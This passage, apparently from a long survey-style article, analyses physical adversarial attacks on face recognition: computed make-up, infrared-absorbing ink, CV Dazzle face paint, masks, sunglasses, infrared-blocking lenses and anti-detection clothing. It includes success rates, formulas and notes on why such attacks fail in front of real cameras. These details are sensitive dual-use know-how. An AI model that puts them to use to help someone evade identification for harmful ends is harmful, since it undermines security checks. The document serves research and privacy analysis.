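| Random natural make-up | 33.73% |
| Computed make-up | 1.22% |

The random make-up lowered recognition by about 14 percentage points, and using a model to choose where to apply it lowered recognition by another 32 points, so make-up alone does not explain the result. But the system missed bare faces in more than half of the frames, which made dodging easier.

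The match threshold may explain part of this. Guetta and colleagues give it as 0.368, and their formula for the digital stage uses cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity). If the threshold is also a distance, a match required a similarity above 0.632, which is strict for a corridor camera. A more lenient threshold might also have let the system recognise some of the faces wearing makeup.

### Ink that only an infrared camera sees

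Make-up has less effect on systems that use near-infrared light, because many cosmetics barely show in it. *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models* (Xie, Wen and colleagues, 2025) uses a transparent ink that absorbs infrared. The skin looks almost normal to a bystander, but the camera records dark patches. The ink removes light from the face, unlike the infrared lamps on the cap described earlier, which added it.

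Since the ink has only one "colour", the program chooses the shape and position of four patches. It describes each one by its centre $(x_i, y_i)$ and eight distances $l_{ij}$ from the centre to the edge, measured at equal angles:

$$\big(x_i+l_{ij}\cos(j\theta),\ \ y_i+l_{ij}\sin(j\theta)\big),\qquad \theta=45^\circ$$

A smooth curve joins the eight points, so the four patches require only 40 numbers, compared with the thousands of pixels in a pair of frames. The program excludes the eyes and mouth, tries a group of random designs, combines and alters them, and keeps those that best fool the model. It needs the model's confidence score for each possible identity but not the model's internal details. A real gate is unlikely to display those scores.

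Ink on skin doesn't look completely black to the camera. The researchers therefore model reflected light as the sum of two parts:

$$R=D_d+\frac{D\,F\,G}{4\cos\theta_l\cos\theta_v}$$

The first part, $D_d$, is light that the skin scatters in all directions. The second part is shine, which depends on how many of the surface's tiny facets face the right way (*D*), how much light they reflect at that angle (*F*) and how much light neighbouring facets block (*G*). The angles $\theta_l$ and $\theta_v$ give the directions of the lamp and the camera. Multiplying the original image by *R* and the lamp's strength predicts the brightness of each patch.

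For the physical test, Xie and colleagues recorded 35 seconds of video, about 350 frames, while the wearer looked ahead, up and to the sides. They mention volunteers but do not say how many. They counted an attack as successful if the system ranked someone else first, and they applied no match threshold.

| Recognition model | Computed ink | Computed without the reflection model | Random ink | Infrared glasses from an earlier study |
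|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeSt | 95% | 84% | 91% | 100% |
| LightCNN | 83% | 19% | 29% | 55% |
| LightCNN-DVG | 80% | 26% | 14% | 23% |
| LightCNN-Rob | 71% | 50% | 50% | 79% |
| Average | 82% | 45% | 46% | 64% |

Without the reflection model, the program treated the ink as pure black, and its patches did no better on average than ink applied at random. Modeling the reflection therefore seems to account for most of the benefit. The 95% for ResNeSt is weak evidence for the method, because random ink fooled that model almost as often.

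The evidence for impersonation is weaker. In the physical tests, the probability assigned to the wearer's true identity fell, but Xie and colleagues do not report how often the chosen target ranked first. They also tested only cameras with 850-nanometre filters, and the ink may look different at other wavelengths. Transparent ink would probably have almost no effect on an ordinary daylight camera with an infrared-cut filter.

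### Area, visibility and goal

These designs involve different compromises between how much of the face they alter and how much attention they attract.

| Design | Area covered | How visible it is | Main goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 6–10% of the aligned image | Bright or unusual frames | Dodging and impersonation |
| Hat sticker | Above the eyes | Obvious at close range | Dodging |
| Printed mask | Nose, mouth and cheeks | A patterned mask, less odd where masks are common | Mostly dodging |
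| Skin stickers | Small areas anywhere on the face | Noticeable | Dodging and impersonation |
| 3D mesh | Part or most of the face | Conspicuous once printed | Impersonation |
| Computed make-up | Selected areas across the face | Looks like everyday make-up | Dodging |
| Infrared-absorbing ink | Four patches away from the eyes and mouth | Nearly invisible, but dark on an infrared camera | Dodging |

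Make-up and ink show that a pattern can work for dodging without being large and colourful, if it is in the right place. Impersonation usually needs finer control, so most attempts use printed patterns with many adjustable pixels. Bright glasses might pass unnoticed in a crowd, but airport staff often ask travellers to remove hats and glasses before an identity check, which is one reason Guetta and colleagues chose make-up.

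## Face paint, coverings and infrared-blocking glasses

Computing a pattern requires a recognition model, which most people don't have. Artists, shops and celebrities recommend methods that don't need one, such as face paint, masks, dark glasses, infrared-blocking lenses and printed clothing. Researchers have tested masks and sunglasses on large sets of photographs. For the other methods, the evidence is often a seller's own page or a trial by one journalist.

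### CV Dazzle and the older detectors

The American artist Adam Harvey started CV Dazzle, short for "computer vision dazzle", in 2010 as part of a master's thesis at New York University. The Indian Express traces the idea to the First World War, when the British painted ships in bold geometric shapes to confuse enemy observers about their speed and direction. Harvey applied it to hair and make-up. Outlook India lists advice from his website, such as hiding the bridge of the nose with hair and covering one side of the face from eyebrow to cheekbone so the two halves no longer match.

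CV Dazzle aims to cause a detection failure. A common detector at the time was the Haar cascade, which Paul Viola and Michael Jones had published in 2001. It moves a small window across the picture and compares the brightness of neighbouring rectangles inside it:

$$h=\sum_{(i,j)\in B}x(i,j)-\sum_{(i,j)\in D}x(i,j)$$

Here $x(i,j)$ is the brightness of a pixel, *B* is a rectangle that is usually brighter in a face, and *D* is a rectangle of the same size that is usually darker. The first comparisons in Viola and Jones's detector relied on the eyes being darker than the cheeks and the bridge of the nose.

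Suppose someone's cheeks have an average brightness of 150 and their eyes 80. The difference is 70, so a detector that requires at least 30 would pass this window. If the person paints black bars on their cheeks and white around their eyes, the averages might become 100 and 120, which makes the difference −20, so the window would fail the check.

The real detector groups several such comparisons into a stage and drops the window as soon as one stage's total is too low. This saves time, because almost every window in a picture contains no face. Paint can therefore hide a face by making every window that fits it closely fail at least one stage. Harvey's advice about the bridge of the nose makes sense against this detector.

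Neural detectors such as RetinaFace learn from many photographs, including faces with fringes, glasses and hard shadows. They use patterns from the whole head rather than a short list of contrasts that every face must show. If paint reverses the contrast around the nose, they can still use the jaw, the mouth and the outline of the face. Neural detectors can also fail, but success against a Haar cascade gives little reason to expect that the same paint will defeat them.

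People who use CV Dazzle often check it on a phone. An Associated Press report carried by TRT World describes the Dazzle Club, a group of London artists who led monthly silent walks in painted faces and checked whether their phone cameras drew a square around the face. A missing square shows only that one phone's detector failed at close range. A police camera with a different detector might still find the painted face, and the face might then match the wearer's record.

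### The advice to protesters in India

CV Dazzle was back in the news in October 2026, when the actor Richa Chadha posted a make-up tutorial for people worried about being filmed at protests in India. The protesters were demanding that the chief election commissioner resign over alleged tampering with the electoral roll. Chadha suggested drawing an extra eye or pair of lips, painting coloured patterns on the skin and covering the eyebrows with concealer.

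Each suggestion could affect a different step of facial recognition. Strong patterns might confuse an old detector, and a painted eye might disrupt alignment. Concealing the eyebrows changes a feature that probably matters to the recognition model, since the computed hat stickers often looked like raised eyebrows. But neither Indian report cites a test of these designs on a current system.

Outlook India and The Indian Express both cite the make-up experiment that Guetta and colleagues ran at Ben-Gurion University. The researchers used a recognition model to choose where to put the make-up, and make-up applied at random worked much less well. This weakens Outlook India's conclusion that anyone could repeat the experiment because it used conventional techniques and neutral colours. The Indian Express correctly notes that the study did not show that unusual make-up or extra facial features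 would reliably work.

Bold face paint also makes the wearer easy for people to spot, so a police officer could follow them through a crowd without any software.

### Masks

A mask hides the nose, mouth and cheeks, so the detector and the recognition model both have less of the face to analyze. NIST's tests count a failure by either one as a miss.

The first of these tests, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020), used 6.2 million photographs of about a million people to test 89 algorithms that developers had submitted before the pandemic. Software drew masks on pictures taken at US border crossings, and the algorithms compared these with unmasked photographs from immigration applications. In November 2020, a follow-up, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B*, added 65 newer algorithms.

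The latest available figures come from Neurotechnology's *FRTE Face Masks Effects*, a summary of NIST's continuing test by a company that took part in it. The table shows how often the best algorithms failed to match two pictures of the same person:

| Results | Algorithms | False matches allowed | Misses without a mask | Misses with a mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | 89 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% | about 5% |
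| November 2020 | 152 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.3–0.5% | 2.4–5% |
| December 2023 | 263 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.13% | 0.60% |

The July figure is for the mask that covered the most of the face, about 70%. Neurotechnology does not say which mask its figure is for, so the rows are not exactly comparable. The stated limit on false matches was also ten times stricter in 2023, which would normally increase misses, so the best algorithms seem to have improved a great deal. NIST may have newer results, but its overview page, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, still listed the November 2020 report as its mask publication as of the page's March 2025 update.

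Many other algorithms did much worse. In July 2020, some missed 20% to 50% of masked faces, despite missing fewer than 1% of bare ones. Among the newer algorithms in November, the equivalent range was 10% to 40%. The same mask might therefore hide someone from one system and barely affect another, and the wearer usually can't tell which algorithm a camera uses.

The mask's position, shape and color also affect error rates. For the median algorithm submitted after the pandemic began, a mask below the nose multiplied misses by about 6, one in a typical position by 20, and one reaching almost to the eyes by 30. Wide masks caused about 1.5 times as many misses as rounder ones. Many algorithms also made more errors with black or red masks than with white or light-blue ones, and Ngan and colleagues could not explain why.

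When the stored photograph also showed a mask, most algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches at the same threshold, because strangers in masks look more alike. A police force that adds masked faces to its watchlist could therefore stop more innocent people in masks.

These results apply less to street cameras than to border checks, because the travellers were mostly looking at the camera and each comparison involved just one stored photograph. The drawn masks had plain colours, so NIST did not test the patterned masks that some sellers advertise as a defence against face recognition. The police cameras in the London trial already missed some volunteers who were not hiding. A mask would probably make them miss more, but we can't tell how many from NIST's tests.

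### Dark glasses

NIST left eyewear out of both 2020 mask reports. The best evidence on sunglasses comes from Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy*. They used a phone app to add dark glasses to 15,088 good-quality photographs, so the original and edited versions differed only around the eyes. They then searched for 575 women and 575 men, all white, among older photographs of the same people without sunglasses.

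The table shows how often the search ranked the wrong person first:

| Change to the new photograph | AdaFace, women | AdaFace, men | ArcFace, women | ArcFace, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sunglasses | 0.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Blur | 0.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sunglasses and blur | 4.5% | 1.6% | 3.7% | 0.9% |
| Sunglasses and low resolution | 3.3% | 0.9% | 3.7% | 0.7% |

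With a sharp picture, sunglasses alone hid only 3 of 575 women (0.5%). Adding blur raised this to 26, so sunglasses are more useful in a poor surveillance picture than in a good one. A larger database would also produce more errors, because it would contain more people who might look similar.

Rankings show only part of the effect of sunglasses, which greatly lowered people's similarity to their own photographs but hardly changed their similarity to strangers. The right person could therefore fall below a street camera's match threshold and still come first in a detective's ranked list.

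Real sunglasses may work somewhat better than the study suggests. In a check on another set of photographs, they lowered similarity more than the digital ones did, perhaps because of bright reflections. But the operator can partly counter sunglasses by adding digital ones to every stored photograph, which recovered up to 38% of the lost accuracy without retraining the model.

### How glasses can block infrared

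Infrared-blocking lenses look clear or lightly tinted to people but dark to an infrared camera. The effect is strong because light from the camera's lamp has to pass through the lens twice, once on the way to the eye and once on the way back. If the lens lets through a share *T* of the light, the eye's brightness in the picture falls to about

$$\frac{I_{glasses}}{I_{bare}}=T^2$$

The online retailer Zenni Optical says on its product page, *Zenni ID Guard™ Coating*, that the coating reflects up to 80% of light between 700 and 1,050 nanometres. If the other 20% passes through the lens on the way to the eye and again on the way back, the eye appears nearly black, at 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of its normal brightness.

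Reflectacles, another brand, sells lenses that absorb infrared light. BGR's *Steer Clear Of Public Facial Recognition With This Simple Glasses Upgrade* calls the lenses reflective but quotes the company as saying they absorb infrared. With either kind of lens, little infrared light returns from the eye, though a reflecting lens might produce a bright glint if it sends the lamp's light straight back. Some Reflectacles also have reflective frames, which can add glare near the eyes.

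Neither kind of lens does much to a daylight camera with an infrared-cut filter, because the filter already removes most of the light that the lens blocks. These lenses matter on systems that supply their own infrared light, such as a phone's face unlock or a security camera at night. Even there, the nose, mouth and jaw remain visible. The infrared picture probably resembles one of a person in dark sunglasses, and most people in dark sunglasses still ranked first in Tian and colleagues' searches.

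Glasses can also emit infrared light. The first Privacy Visor, from Isao Echizen's group at Japan's National Institute of Informatics, had small infrared lamps around the eyes and nose. They brightened areas that are dark in the pattern a Haar cascade matches, much as white paint does. A later version replaced the lamps with a patterned visor that reflects light. Wang and colleagues, who built the infrared laser glasses, found that current detectors detect the faces in Privacy Visor's published images. This is strong evidence against relying on the product today, since a maker would normally publish images in which it worked.

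One clothing brand sells a coat with infrared lamps in the hood, meant to dazzle night-vision cameras. The lamps act on the camera's sensor, so the age of the face detector matters less.

### What tests of the glasses show

Zenni launched ID Guard, a coating for glasses, in July 2025. Help Net Security's *Zenni ID Guard disrupts unwanted infrared facial tracking* (2025) largely repeats the company's announcement. Doud (2025) reports that, according to Zenni's director of digital innovation, the coating was originally meant to make glasses more comfortable outdoors. Doud's claim that most facial recognition uses infrared light is true of many phones and laptops, but searches of passport, police and social-media photographs rely mainly on ordinary pictures.

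The most useful test is in *Zenni’s Anti-Facial Recognition Glasses are Eyewear for Our Paranoid Age*, from the technology news site 404 Media. Zenni's lenses made it impossible to unlock an iPhone with Face ID and turned the wearer's eyes black in infrared photographs. But according to the article, someone who takes an ordinary picture of the wearer in daylight still has "a good chance" of finding a match in a face database.

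The physics supports that judgement, but 404 Media states it as an expectation and gives no match scores. A later blog post, *Anti-Surveillance Tech Is Coming as the Demand for Anti-AI Detection Increases*, makes the stronger claim that the wearer is "still perfectly identifiable".

A failed phone unlock is also weak evidence of how surveillance cameras would perform. A phone can reject an unclear face because the owner can type a passcode instead. A night-time security camera has a different threshold and may need much less detail to raise an alert. Zenni Optical says on its website that results vary with the technology and surroundings, and it does not guarantee anonymity.

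The evidence for Reflectacles is thinner. *Reflectacles review doubles as a privacy PSA for readers navigating biometric tracking* reports that Morris, a customer, could not see his eyes on the cameras he tried, but he did not run any face-matching software. He also wore the dark lenses, and ordinary sunglasses would hide the eyes from many cameras too. A better test would compare the glasses with plain sunglasses of the same shape, by day and at night, and report the similarity scores.

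PetaPixel's *These ‘Anti-Facial Recognition’ Glasses Block Surveillance Cameras* describes another company, Solir Optics, which sells sunglasses for $70 to $100 using lens technology first developed for cannabis growers. The company says its lenses can interfere with retinal scans. But a retinal scan examines the back of the eye at very close range, so blocking one doesn't show that the lenses would stop a camera from recognising a face across a shop.

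PetaPixel also covers A-Morir's 3D-printed sunglasses, which cost up to $725 and have black-and-white patterns based on dazzle camouflage. The article reports no tests of either product. The A-Morir frames resemble the patterned glasses in earlier studies, but those worked because a program adjusted their colours against a particular model, an advantage that a pattern chosen by a designer lacks.

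### Clothing that hides a person

Some printed clothing targets object detectors, software that labels people and vehicles in a video but doesn't recognize faces. A detector might draw a box around a pedestrian and record that a person passed at noon, without identifying them. Many face-recognition systems search the frame directly for faces, so hiding the body from an object detector may not affect them.

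A recent example is noRecognition, a project by Bill Swearingen that TechCrunch reported on in August 2026. *Anti-Surveillance Tech Is Coming* explains that a program generated a pattern, tested it on detection software and used the result to improve the next one. After about 31 million tests, Swearingen had scored patterns on 11 detection models, including one from a real surveillance camera.

The project says its patterns prevented detection 61.7% of the time on the model from the camera, 90% on a common person detector and 86% on face detection. It compared each pattern with a plain black panel of the same size, which helps separate the effect of the design from the effect of covering something up. But no single pattern defeated all 11 models, and nearly all the results come from simulated printing and photography.

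These percentages also overstate how long someone could stay undetected over several frames. If the wearer had an independent 61.7% chance of escaping detection in each frame, they would escape in all of ten frames less than 1% of the time. The real chance would be higher because consecutive frames look alike, but still below 61.7%.

Swearingen tried one pattern outdoors. He covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with it and drove it past a camera made by Flock, a US company best known for number-plate readers. He said it worked, although the wheels caused problems. This was a single demonstration by the pattern's creator, on a car rather than a face.

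Clothing of this kind may still help someone avoid automatic tracking. If the software never labels the wearer as a person, it may create no searchable record of their visit. But the camera still records the face. An investigator who watches the footage later can crop the face and run it through a recognition system, where a pattern on a jacket makes no difference.

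## Why attacks work less well in front of a camera than in a computer

A pattern computed on photographs has to survive two conversions before it can fool a camera system. A printer, a projector or a make-up artist turns it into something physical, and the camera turns that back into pixels. In their survey of 40 papers, Wang and colleagues explain that both steps lose information. The first loss depends on the equipment and on how well the material holds ink. The second depends on the camera, light, weather, viewing angle and distance.

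### The size of the gap

Three studies each give an attack's success rates both on a computer and in front of a camera. Guetta and colleagues tested their computed make-up. Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Mask*, printed the AdvMask pattern on fabric face masks. Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, printed a grey patch for the forehead.

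The table shows how often the system failed to recognise the wearer. The last column gives the failure rate in front of the same camera when the person wore random make-up or a plain blue mask.

| Attack | Model | In the computer | In front of the camera | Random make-up or plain mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make-up | ArcFace | 100% | 98.8% | 66.3% |
| Fabric mask | ArcFace | 99.6% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
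| Forehead patch, LFW database | ArcFace | 80.7% | 63–66% | – |
| Forehead patch, LFW database | FaceNet | 86.4% | 92–96% | – |

The mask's success rate fell by only about 5 percentage points, but the system recognised the wearer 14 times as often, in 5.7% of video frames compared with 0.4% of altered photographs. For someone who has to pass a camera without a single match, that increase matters more than the drop in success rate.

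The success rates for the forehead patch on FaceNet measure different things, so the higher rate in front of a camera doesn't show that the patch works better there than in a computer. The computer test counted a success when the similarity between two pictures of the wearer fell below the match threshold. The video test counted one when the system identified the wearer as someone else. Kaznacheev and colleagues also give no video results for the same people without the patch. In their computer test, FaceNet failed on 16% of faces with a simple rectangle on the forehead and on 68% with a piece of someone else's forehead. Much of the video result may therefore come simply from covering the forehead.

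Projected patterns also work less well in front of a camera, especially against the model used to compute them. When Jiang and colleagues projected patterns onto five real people, the similarity to the target fell by an average of 0.17 on that model, but by only about 0.07 on the other two. The camera probably destroys the fine detail that fits one particular model and keeps the broader changes. Part of the drop comes from the scoring, which used the best of five images in the computer but the best of only three photographs.

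### What happens to the pattern

Printers don't reproduce an attack's colours exactly. In the glasses study, printing and scanning changed each pixel far more than a digital attack needs to. A pattern designed to allow for these errors can still work almost as well. ArcFace recognised people in 4.6% of frames when Zolfi and colleagues printed the mask on paper and in 5.7% when they printed it on fabric, which reproduces colours less accurately. Xie and colleagues avoid most of this problem by using infrared ink and relying on a patch's shape and position, which change less than its colour does.

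A sticker can also be the wrong size or sit in the wrong place. *Robust Attacks on Deep Learning Face Recognition in the Physical World* (2020) notes that the right size is hard to estimate because faces differ in size and the camera photographs them from different angles. Kaznacheev and colleagues found that removing the lower edge of the forehead patch, just above the eyebrows, almost eliminated its effect, while trimming the top hardly mattered, so a patch worn slightly too high might fail.

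In the make-up study, the system recognised eight of the 20 people wearing computed make-up in at least one frame. For seven of those eight, all the matches came from only one of the two cameras. The cameras differed in both viewing angle and lighting, so either or both may explain the difference.

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021) tested separately how lighting and facial expression affect sticker attacks on ArcFace. Three people wore stickers computed for a neutral expression in normal light. Changing the lamp's brightness moved the similarity by at most 0.07, while changing the expression moved it by up to 0.21. When one person opened their mouth, the similarity to their own record rose from 0.50 to 0.65, enough to count as a match at many thresholds. Including different expressions when computing the stickers lowered the open-mouth similarity from 0.65 to 0.54.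 The lamp was always in front of the face in a windowless room, so the test provides little evidence about sunlight and shadow.

A face covers fewer pixels when it is farther from the camera. A full-HD camera with a 60° view records a face about 500 pixels wide at 50 cm and 50 pixels wide at 5 m. Between those distances, a detail 3 mm across shrinks from ten pixels wide to one. The software enlarges the small face to the 112-pixel width that ArcFace takes as input, but this can't restore the lost detail.

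Motion blur removes detail in a similar way. Someone who walks across that camera's view at 1.4 metres per second moves 28 mm during an exposure of 1/50 of a second. At 5 m, this smears each point over about nine pixels. With an exposure of 1/1000 of a second, the smear is half a pixel.

Video compression discards more detail. The corridor cameras in the make-up study sent ten full-HD frames a second at no more than 1,280 kilobits per second, or about 16 kilobytes per frame. An uncompressed frame takes about 6 megabytes, nearly 400 times as much. Guetta and colleagues did not test how much compression affected the make-up, and none of the three studies in the table measured the effects of blur or compression separately.

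Finally, in front of a camera, the software aligns the face after the pattern is already on it, and the pattern may shift the estimated position of the eyes. Kaznacheev and colleagues avoided this problem by placing their digital patch at a fixed position on faces that the software had already aligned. Such errors matter more when the face is small. The make-up study accepted faces as narrow as 15 pixels, in which the eyes are about five pixels apart. Placing one eye a single pixel too high would tilt the aligned face by about 11°.

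These losses hurt impersonation more than dodging. Blur and low resolution damage the computed pattern, but they also make the face harder to recognise, which helps dodging. In the sunglasses study, blur greatly increased the number of misses. Impersonation works only if the camera captures enough of the pattern to make the face resemble someone else's.

### Why the number of frames matters

If a system finds a match in a share *p* of the frames that show a person, and each frame is independent of the others, the chance of at least one match in *n* frames is

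$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

The system in the make-up study recognised people in about 1.2% of frames. Over 100 frames, or ten seconds of its video, the chance of at least one recognition would be 1 − 0.988¹⁰⁰, about 70%. A dodging attack that works in 98.8% of frames would therefore probably fail before the person left the corridor.

The same arithmetic favours an impersonator. An attack that works in only 1% of frames would succeed at least once in 200 frames about 87% of the time.

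Many systems wait for several matching frames before they act, which changes both results:

| Matching frames required | Dodger recognised (1.2% of 100 frames) | Impersonator accepted (1% of 200 frames) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 87% |
| 2 | 34% | 60% |
| 3 | 12% | 32% |
| 7 within any 10 in a row | under one in a billion | under one in a billion |

Waiting for more frames makes it easier to dodge recognition but harder to impersonate someone, so an operator can't choose one rule that works best against both.

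However, real frames are not independent, because a pattern that fails in one frame will probably fail in the next, and a pattern may work better on one wearer than another. If each frame in the make-up study had carried an independent 1.2% chance of recognition, the system would have recognised about 14 of the 20 people at least once, but it recognised only eight.

The published percentages correspond to only 24 recognised frames, and these were clustered, with six showing the same man on the same camera. The system needed seven frames to raise an alert, so none of the 20 people set it off, though that man may have been one frame short.

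Clustering makes it less likely that any frame matches, but more likely that many nearby frames do. Zolfi and colleagues required seven matches within ten frames. If frames were independent and the recognition rate were 5.7%, any given ten frames would have about a two in ten million chance of meeting that rule. Yet the system identified one of the 30 people wearing the fabric mask. The last row of the table therefore greatly underestimates the risk to a dodger whose pattern fails at one angle. It also underestimates the chances of an impersonator who finds a pose that works and holds it.

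An attacker who impersonates someone may also need to avoid being recognised as themselves, which is called dodging. *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2024) found, in digital tests on models unknown to the attacker, that most images that succeeded at impersonation failed at dodging. The altered face matched both the target and the attacker. This might not matter at a door that checks only for authorised staff, but if the door also checks a list of banned people, an attacker on that list could match both lists.

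### How study design affects the results

Most physical tests take place in settings much easier to control than a street. In their survey, Wang and colleagues cite 26 studies as examples of laboratory testing and only four as examples of testing in uncontrolled conditions. Two of those four, the mask and make-up studies, took place in corridors.

A large set of images can come from only a few people. The sticker study described its evaluation as the largest of its kind, but its 5,880 images came from ten people who sat 50 cm from the camera. Zhou and colleagues tested dodging with the infrared cap on one wearer. In the sticker study, the camera moved on a rail by up to 5° to either side and 2° up or down. This makes the comparison easy to repeat, but covers much less movement than a person makes while walking.

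Tests on small groups leave wide uncertainty even when the results look perfect. No alerts among 20 people is statistically compatible with a true alert rate of up to about 14%. Filming each person for longer does little to reduce this uncertainty, because the differences between faces remain.

The way a study counts success can raise the figure further. Jiang and colleagues kept only the best photograph, which suits an impersonator who can try again but would make no sense for dodging. The size of the database also matters if success means that the system picks the wrong person. In Kaznacheev and colleagues' indoor videos, FaceNet misidentified the wearer in 92.0% of frames when using the LFW database, which has 5,749 people, and in 99.1% when using CelebA, which has 10,177. The larger database offers more possible lookalikes, although its photographs also differ in other ways.

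Studies often omit their match thresholds or report them in ways that are hard to compare. In their mask study, Zolfi and colleagues used a similarity threshold of 0.38, which they say allowed false matches in 1% of comparisons. The corridor system in the make-up study was much stricter. It used a cosine distance threshold of 0.42, so a match required a similarity above 0.58. The results depended on this threshold, not the 0.368 used at the design stage.

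### The tests closest to a street camera

The mask study comes closest to ordinary surveillance. Fifteen men and fifteen women each walked along a corridor seven times, past a network security camera connected to a complete recognition system. They walked once with no mask and once in each of six masks: a plain blue one, one with random colours, two printed with the lower half of a face, and two with the computed pattern, one on paper and one on fabric.

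| What the person wore | Frames in which the system recognised them |
|---|---|
| No mask | 74.8% |
| Random colours | 54.8% |
| Plain blue mask | 53.0% |
| Printed male face | 30.9% |
| Printed female face | 28.4% |
| Computed pattern on fabric | 5.7% |
| Computed pattern on paper | 4.6% |

A mask printed with somebody else's nose and mouth can cause many misses without any computation. The computed pattern did much better, hiding 29 of the 30 people under the seven-in-ten rule, while no other mask hid more than five. The researchers made dodging harder by adding digital masks to some of the stored photographs, but they computed the pattern on the same ArcFace model that the camera system used, an advantage a passer-by would not have.

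The make-up study is more realistic in that respect because its corridor system used a different model, but all 20 participants were aged 20 to 28. *Adversarial Camouflage*, published five years later, still describes transferring make-up attacks to the real world as challenging.

Kaznacheev and colleagues also tested in daylight. They had ten people walk towards the camera for 60 seconds, indoors and outdoors, turning their heads by up to 15°. ArcFace misidentified them 2 to 5 percentage points more often outdoors than indoors. But in their list of limitations, the researchers describe the physical test as taking place in controlled indoor conditions, which conflicts with their table of results.

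None of these three tests involved a crowd, night-time video or a camera high above a street. The police trial in London had crowds and ordinary movement, but nobody in it wore a computed pattern. A convincing street test would film the same people moving normally through a crowd, with and without the pattern.

### Repeat tests and benchmarks

Guesmi and colleagues reviewed 94 physical attacks on many kinds of vision system in 2023 and called for standard benchmarks and ways of measuring success. Face recognition still lacks a widely used benchmark for physical attacks. *Ghost Attack* provides shared test images, but these can't be used to measure how well a pattern works with a new printer, camera or wearer.

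A few researchers have repeated earlier attacks to compare them with their own. The sticker study repeated AdvHat, Komkov and Petiushko's hat sticker. In the original test, only one of ten people wearing the sticker had a similarity score above 0.2. In the repeat, all ten did, with an average of 0.38, and only five would have escaped recognition at a threshold of 0.35.

In the repeat, the sticker lowered the average score by 0.54, which agrees with the original drop of more than 0.5 in most cases. Whether this defeated recognition depended on the starting score. People without a sticker scored 0.92 on average because the stored photograph came from the same session as the test. Most would score much lower against an old passport photograph.

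Results can also vary within one study. For three of the ten people, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition* reports average scores of 0.25, 0.31 and 0.28 with its own sticker in one comparison and 0.50, 0.44 and 0.50 in another. Both comparisons used a neutral expression and normal light, though some other detail of the set-up may have changed. The difference between the two sets of scores is larger than the study's reported improvement over AdvHat.

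The most recent comparison, *From Pixels to Reality* (Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues, 2026), tested patterns against a commercial camera by showing them on a phone held near the mouth. Five volunteers made 125 attempts with each method. The new pattern stopped the camera from identifying the person in 48% of attempts, and a smoother version did so in 56%. Three earlier methods, including AdvMask, worked in 24% to 28%.

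AdvMask's 28% is far below its result in the corridor, but a phone screen covers less of the face than a mask and does not bend around the nose. Leonenkova and colleagues also did not know or have access to the camera's model, so the lower rate reflects this as well as the physical losses. They say that a black, white or randomly patterned screen did not prevent recognition, but they give no figures.

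Scores on an open model predicted success on the camera poorly. One earlier method, Sibling-Attack, lowered the similarity on MobileFaceNet to 0.20, close to the new pattern's 0.17, but it worked only half as often as the new pattern on the commercial camera.

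## How well attacks transfer from one recognition system to another

Most people who want to avoid a camera don't know its model or the software that processes its pictures. For an attack prepared on other equipment to work, the disturbance has to reach the new camera's sensor, and the altered picture has to cause errors in recognition software that the attacker has never examined. Researchers call both "transfer", but a method can do well at one and badly at the other.

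As a rough formula, the chance that an attack works on an unfamiliar system is

$$P = P_{camera}\times P_{model}$$

$P_{camera}$ is the chance that the disturbance reaches the sensor in a usable form, and $P_{model}$ is the chance that it then fools the recognition model. For example, if an infrared pattern fooled 80% of models but only 30% of daylight cameras let enough infrared through, it would work on 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% of systems. Most published transfer rates estimate only $P_{model}$, because researchers test several models on the same set of pictures.

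### Transfer between cameras

Dazzle barely depends on the recognition model, but differences in the lens, the aim and the exposure can make its effect very uncertain. Under the same blue laser light, one of Ritt's two cameras lost 62% of its picture width and the other lost 17%.

Infrared methods depend on the camera's filter, and the same security camera may block infrared by day and admit it at night. They also depend on how a material reflects infrared. Idiap, a Swiss research institute, tested ordinary spoofs, such as masks and photographs of another person, on systems that compared near-infrared pictures with stored visible-light photographs. Most of the spoofs scored below the match threshold, but photographs from a laser printer matched 97% to 100% of the time because toner reflects infrared strongly. Two printouts that look alike to a person can therefore give different results with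 an infrared camera.

Stripes from a flickering laser depend on the sensor's timing. In *They See Me Rollin'*, they appeared on all seven rolling-shutter cameras but not on the camera that exposed all its rows at once. The laser glasses have to work across both cameras and recognition models, because the camera's lenses produce the ring pattern and the resulting face image then has to fool a particular model. A simulation made for one camera may predict the wrong rings on another.

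The camera may be the main obstacle to transferring ultraviolet attacks between systems. *Omni-Angle Assault*, the 2025 attack with emitters on a hat, uses reinforcement learning, a form of computerised trial and error, to choose settings such as distance, power and wavelength. The abstract claims a substantially higher black-box success rate but gives no figures. Ultraviolet light lies below 400 nanometres, outside the usual CMOS sensitivity range given in the laser-glasses study, so results from one camera may not reliably predict results from another.

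Any ordinary camera can pick up paint and printed patterns, but each camera records their colours differently. Liu and colleagues accounted for this by simulating camera processing in ProjAttacker. A pattern that works under many settings is more likely to work on an unfamiliar camera, but the simulator covers only the camera's software processing, not its lens or filter.

### Why a pattern can fool a model it was not made for

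A pattern that disrupts the facial features one model relies on may also work against another, because models trained in similar ways tend to rely on similar features. Developers train face recognition models to do the same job, often with similar training formulas, called losses, and sometimes with the same photographs. Four of the ten models in *Adversarial Camouflage* learned from a single collection called Glint360K. Models can rely on similar features even though their embeddings have no common coordinates. For example, the 200th number in an ArcFace embedding has nothing to do with the 200th in a FaceNet embedding.

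The approximation used earlier for worn patterns, in which the change in similarity is a sum over pixels, gives an idea of how much should carry over. Let $g_s$ list how sensitive the surrogate's score is to each pixel, and let $g_t$ do the same for the target model. A small change of size ε that follows $g_s$ exactly lowers the surrogate's score by $\varepsilon\|g_s\|$. It changes the target's score by about

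$$\Delta S_t\approx-\varepsilon\,\|g_t\|\cos\theta$$

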